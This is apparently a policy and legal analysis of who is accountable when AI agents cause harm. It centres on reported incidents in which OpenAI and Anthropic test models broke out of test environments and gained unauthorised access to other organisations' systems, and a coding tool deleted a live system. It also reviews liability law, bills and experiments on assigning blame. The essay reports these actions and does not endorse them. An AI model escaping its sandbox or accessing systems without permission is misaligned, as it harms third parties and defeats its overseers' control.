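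A company can be responsible whether its models were tools or were misaligned. If the models were tools, responsibility falls on whoever used them. In the Perplexity case, this led to a dispute about whether the user or the vendor had entered Amazon's store. OpenAI, however, was developer, deployer and user at once, because it had built these models, set up the tests and started them. If the models were misaligned, OpenAI had still trained them, reduced their safeguards and failed to act on an early warning. Deborah Johnson similarly argued that the designer of her imaginary worm takes a risk by releasing something unpredictable.

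OpenAI's account may be the more damaging one for the company. If a court asked only what somebody had told the tool to do, OpenAI could truthfully answer that nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. But once OpenAI accepts that its models can depart from their tasks, a court would want to know what it did to contain them, and the failures OpenAI itself has listed would weaken its defence.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated animals. The group sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A harmless chatbot with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a dangerous system with an owner is a pit bull. A harmless system without an owner is a fox, and a dangerous one is a wolf. Farrar gives the Hugging Face incident as one example of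 a wolf, but the pit bull category seems right, because OpenAI still owned the models when they broke in, and it began stopping the tests once it noticed what was happening.

### Ohm's problem with intent

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident. The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the CyberScoop reporter Derek Johnson (2026) explains why the real case is much harder to prosecute.

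The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and software is not a person. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known those facts, but no one at OpenAI had asked the models to break in, and the company connected them to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not be looking at a charge under the law as it stands.

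Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* disagrees, arguing that OpenAI's own announcement shows every element of the crime. The announcement shows access without permission, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues more convincingly that a company can plead ignorance only the first time. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that by the end of July, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Kajunju thinks that after several such incidents, another would be at least "knowing". But a company can know that its models sometimes break into other people's computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one at the time. His argument seems more useful for proving carelessness than intent.

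Ohm's substitution also hides a gap in civil law. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this applies only if the employee has committed a tort. A tort requires breaking a legal duty, and a program has no legal duties. The institute treats this as a reason to give AI agents such duties. A victim could instead sue the company directly for its own conduct.

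Even so, on 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Carelessness, defective products and unfair practices

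Ohm told the senators that some existing laws might work without proof of intent to hack. He mentioned negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. For the most serious cases, he also proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful.

| Legal route | What someone would have to show | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
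| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm | deciding how much care is reasonable for such tests |
| Product liability | a defective product caused the harm | OpenAI never sold the research model |
| Consumer protection | OpenAI's practices were unfair or deceptive | the tests were internal |
| Ohm's strict liability | an AI agent caused the harm | it needs a new law, and the harm may not be of the right kind |

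Negligence seems to fit this case best. It concerns what people at OpenAI should have done, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the models were tools or intended anything. OpenAI has said that monitoring would have alerted it earlier. In California, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, though it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. That argument will be harder to make in future cases because of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

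Hawthorne points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence has a limit, because reasonable care may not eliminate the risk. A company could monitor every test and isolate its models properly, and the models could still get out. The victim would then have no claim for negligence, much as in Matthias's responsibility gap. This incident is not a good example of that problem because OpenAI had left out so many precautions.

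Product liability could help in such cases, because most American states allow some claims over defective products without proof of carelessness. But the claimant first has to show that the software is a product and not a service or a form of expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) considers this dispute central to lawsuits over chatbots. A research model that no customer has used is even less likely to count as a product. A product liability claim would suit PocketOS better, since it was using a coding assistant that Cursor offers to customers.

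Consumer protection law has a similar difficulty. State attorneys general are exploring its use, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. But MLex (2026) reports that some observers see a mismatch between these laws and internal tests of noncommercial products. Ferguson used to favour a narrow reading. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the law required proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. The FTC dropped the order in December 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that the agency would not impose broad restrictions on AI tools merely because someone could misuse them.

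His remarks about agents are consistent with this. Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI had no customer to blame for what happened at Hugging Face. But the FTC would still have to identify an injury to consumers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data, so the agency might have to look at Hugging Face's users or at what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards.

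Ohm's strict liability proposal would cover physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, and a website for AI developers may not count as critical infrastructure. His other proposal fits the case better. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested amending the hacking law so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack.

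### The investigation and the bills

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation became public on 30 September but began earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). It reportedly concerns the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of test environments. On 15 October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the companies have to answer questions they did not choose.

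The White House wants to rely on liability instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Several leading companies have signed voluntary commitments on testing.

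This policy works only if existing law makes someone liable. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His worry is reasonable for hacking law but too pessimistic for negligence law, at least when a company has been as careless as OpenAI was.

Members of Congress have put forward several proposals:

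- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the standards agency NIST to write standards that help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.
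- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act, still an outline, would make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.

All of these put duties on companies or give them guidance, and none would make an agent itself liable. A kill switch would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI didn't notice what its models were doing. Standards for identifying agents might not have helped Hugging Face either, since a model breaking out of a test is unlikely to carry a label naming its owner. The Hawley-Murphy bill would at least have given OpenAI a reason to switch on its monitoring. Trahan's draft is the only one of the five that clearly deals with Hawthorne's problem,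 because under it the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

Their prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's stance puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies at a House hearing on 2 December. Representative Maxwell Frost said companies could not claim that their models were "simply too strong or unpredictable to control" if they left gaps in their own systems.

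Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who urged Congress to use existing laws, agreed with Frost about who was responsible. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", he said, and the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. The Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, were inadequate before considering new ones. Ohm had described a gap in that act to the Senate two months earlier. It requires a person who intended the access, and nobody has found such a person at OpenAI.

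## Experiments on how describing software as an agent changes blame

Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the break-in, expecting readers to judge the same events differently. Andrew Ferguson's complaint about human-like language rests on a similar belief. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that treating a system as autonomous tempts people to blame it instead of the humans behind it. Experiments on several thousand people now provide a rough test of these claims. Blame seems to depend heavily on who chose the harmful act and, at most, slightly on the wording.

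A client who hears "the agent deleted the file" might blame the software because it carried out the deletion, because the client thinks it chose to do so without orders, or because the word "agent" brings a person to mind. To find out which of these reasons matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed, which is hard to do in a believable story.

### Who chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with about 690 paid participants in Britain and the United States, recruited through the research website Prolific. Each participant read one short story about a theft from hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also judged how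 likely the losses would have been without that party.

In the first study, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45, an effect size of 0.66. Effect size is the gap divided by the typical variation among participants, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

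The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Brown either orders the hack, asks the AI only for money, or tells it only that he wants to fund a political campaign, after which the AI sets out to gain money and influence. The third study swapped Brown and the AI, and the fourth added the AI's developer. Each cell below gives the average rating for causing the losses, then for blame.

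| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82, 87 | 62, 47 | |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51, 50 | 80, 74 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48, 49 | 78, 73 | |
| AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 84, 87 | 56, 57 | |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 93, 94 | 27, 26 | |
| Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 86, 88 | 54, 49 | 78, 78 |
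| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped tests | 38, 36 | 73, 68 | 82, 82 |

Brown's blame falls from 87 to 50 when he asks for money instead of ordering a hack (effect size 1.36), and the AI's rises from 47 to 74 (0.86). Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy. But Brown is a criminal in only one of the two stories, so his own conduct could explain much of the change. A better test of independence compares the story in which the AI chooses only the means with the one in which it also chooses the goal, and the ratings hardly differed between those two. Participants seem to have cared about who chose the crime, and not much about how independent the AI was beyond that.

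They also blamed a human more than an AI that did the same thing. When the hacker had chosen to hack, the blame ratings were 94 for a human and 74 for an AI (0.94). When the hacker was following an order, the ratings were 87 for a human and 47 for an AI (1.51). Ohm's substitution would therefore probably make readers angrier at whoever did the hacking, though these ratings don't show whether the anger would extend to the employer.

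The developer had skipped the security tests in the case where the AI chose the hack, and had run them but ignored the results in the case where Brown chose it. Participants thought the developer that skipped the tests was less able to foresee the harm (62 against 81), but they blamed it about as much. On this point they were stricter than the majority's test in the Quoine case.

When Brown asked only for money, adding the developer also lowered the blame Brown received, from 50 to 36, and left the AI's about the same. Yet Brown behaved worse in the version with the developer, where he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Some of the blame seems to have shifted from Brown to the developer, although the two figures come from separate groups recruited for different studies.

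In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, much like the model and harness at PocketOS. When the AI chose to hack, participants gave the tool a blame score of 79, the model 70 and Brown only 28. The tool may have scored higher than the model because of the word "agentic" or because it was closer to the theft. The drop in Brown's score from the second study is more striking, since he acted the same way in both. Describing the AI in more detail apparently led people to blame its user less.

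### The same warning from a simpler device

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, used a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car with right of way approaches. An AI assistant is either switched off or warns the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. If the cars crashed, switching the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47. If the driver avoided the crash, switching it on lowered the driver's rating by 43 and raised the assistant's by 137, so the assistant got more credit than blame. Whether the assistant used voice or vibration made no difference.

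Another 194 people read the crash story with a device that did not use AI. Switching the device on did not significantly change how responsible they rated either the driver or the device. Participants had described both the AI assistant and the simpler device as tools, but they assigned a share of the responsibility only to the AI. Persuading people to call an AI a tool may therefore not stop them from holding it responsible.

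Longin and colleagues conclude that an AI's advice reduces the driver's responsibility and a simple device's does not, but their data only weakly support a difference between the two. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 with the simple device, and the margins of error overlap. The evidence that people gave the AI itself some responsibility is fairly good.

People can hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's teammate is an AI rather than another person. In four studies with 1,801 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 2026) described a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI or another person. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story does not say which member made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.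 They assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being the employee themselves.

Participants also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human teammate. In the study that measured this, the difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points. Participants using the slider could only give one party more responsibility by taking it from the other, so it can't show whether they thought there was more responsibility overall. But the result fits Brown's story. When a story doesn't specify who chose the harmful act, people seem to assume that the AI was following instructions and assign more responsibility to the human, but they assign more to the AI when told that it chose the act.

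### Changing only the words

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to changing the wording alone. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew". In the other, a company had designed it to provide such advice. The average responsibility ratings, out of 100, were almost the same:

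| Party | Chatbot worded as an agent | Chatbot worded as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 | 49 |
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the agent wording led students with little experience of AI to assign more responsibility to the chatbot, and led all the students to assign less to the company. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the averages, which show students assigning the company slightly more responsibility in the agent version. The claim comes from a regression that lets the effect of wording vary with experience, and in such a model the estimate for wording alone can apply to people at one level of experience instead of the whole group. The two versions also differed in content, since only the agent version mentions an error, stating that Dr. A.I. "made an error".

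A larger experiment found even less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read articles with anthropomorphic wording, such as that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on any of the three rankings.

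Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles strongly changed their views on AI's effect on society but not their rankings of users and developers, so views on responsibility may simply be hard to change with one short reading session. The experiment also tested whether human-like wording in general articles affects later judgements about other incidents, not whether calling the software an agent in an incident report affects judgements about that incident.

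Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found that describing an AI as a "tool" or an "agent" changed how human-like people thought it was and how they divided credit and responsibility. This is evidence that the word has an effect, but deciding who gets credit for a portrait is quite different from deciding who pays for a lost database.

Employers increasingly call their software an employee, which goes further than calling it an agent. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 813 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The managers were told that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. They then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI.

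On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect, but it did have one among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Their own share of accountability fell from 51 to about 42 points, and the AI's rose from 19 to about 27. They also did worse at finding the errors. In an earlier survey for the same project, 23% of managers worked in such organisations. If the proportion was similar in the experiment, only about 60 of these managers saw each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. The versions also differed in more than the label, because the AI employee, ALEX-3, had been on the manager's team for six months, whereas the manager had only recently started using the AI tool.

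*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes this research in Harvard Business Review. The consulting firm BCG's summary of the article reports the shifts of 9 and 8 points as results from "more than 1,200 managers" without mentioning the subgroup, so a reader would think the label affects everyone.

The table below sets out what each comparison isolates and what else changed with it.

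| Comparison | Main difference | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues: AI assistant on or off | what the system did | what the driver knew |
| Carro and Lagnado: AI chooses the means, or the goal too | how independent it was | what Brown said to it |
| Longin and colleagues: AI or simpler device | whether the story called it AI | what readers assumed it could do |
| Petersen and Almor: agent or instrument | the wording | whether the story mentioned an error |
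| Hou and colleagues: human-like or plain articles | the wording | very little |
| Wiles and colleagues: AI tool or AI employee | the label | its history and place in the team |

### The argument about "autonomous"

In *The accountability vacuum*, an article for the newsletter of SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, Medsker and Virmani (2026) worry mainly about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it to mean that a system works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it to mean the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles, which no current AI has. Medsker and Virmani argue that companies benefit from confusing the two meanings. Explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" sounds complete, but it "redirects scrutiny away from the human decisions" about training, permissions and deployment.

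One of their main cases doesn't fit this well. In December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may well be a moral crumple zone, since the engineer had no chance to stop the deletion. But Amazon blamed a person without calling the software autonomous.

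The experiments support part of the argument. Brown got much less blame when the AI chose the hack, so a company that persuades people that its software made the choice may reduce the blame on whoever was using it. But readers may be responding to what "autonomous" implies about the events rather than to any suggestion that the software is a person. "The agent acted autonomously" normally implies that nobody ordered the act, which is relevant to blame if true. Replacing "autonomously" with "without instructions" would probably have much the same effect.

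Participants still blamed people when an AI was involved. The developer's blame rating was 82 in a story that said the AI had decided "autonomously". In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a fully autonomous system less responsible than the supervisor of a supervised one, but they held the other potentially liable parties more responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who believed machines can be blamed gave an AI about as much blame as its designer and user, so they did not excuse the humans. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, British participants blamed a person more for harmful content made with a language model than for harmful content made without one.

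Leaving people out of a report is probably the greater risk. Participants could rate Brown's developer only when the story included one, and they then blamed the developer heavily. Medsker and Virmani recommend that any incident report citing "autonomous behavior" also name the human decisions that set the system's permissions. These experiments support that advice better than they support a ban on the word. "The agent autonomously deleted the file" would mislead the law firm's client far less if the client read in the next sentence that the office manager had changed the drive and nobody had cleared the log.

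### Ratings and verdicts

Most of these participants read a few paragraphs of fiction and rated blame on a slider, which is very different from deciding a legal case. When the AI chose both the goal and the hack, Brown had only talked about his political plans, yet he still received a blame rating of 49 out of 100. It is hard to imagine a court making him pay for any of the losses, let alone half.

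The stories also settled facts that people argue about in real disputes. Participants knew that the AI had chosen to hack the bank, whereas the public still doesn't know whether PocketOS had switched on Cursor's guardrails. Jurors hear from both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to discuss the case with one another. A trial might weaken the effect of a single word, or strengthen it if a lawyer repeats the word throughout.

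Most samples consisted of English speakers recruited online, and one consisted of American students. The managers who reviewed documents were doing a task closer to their real work, but they faced no consequences for assigning accountability to an AI. A better test would give mock jurors the logs and contracts from a case like PocketOS's. These documents would call the software an "agent" for half the jurors and a "program" for the rest, and all the jurors would divide the damages among the four companies.
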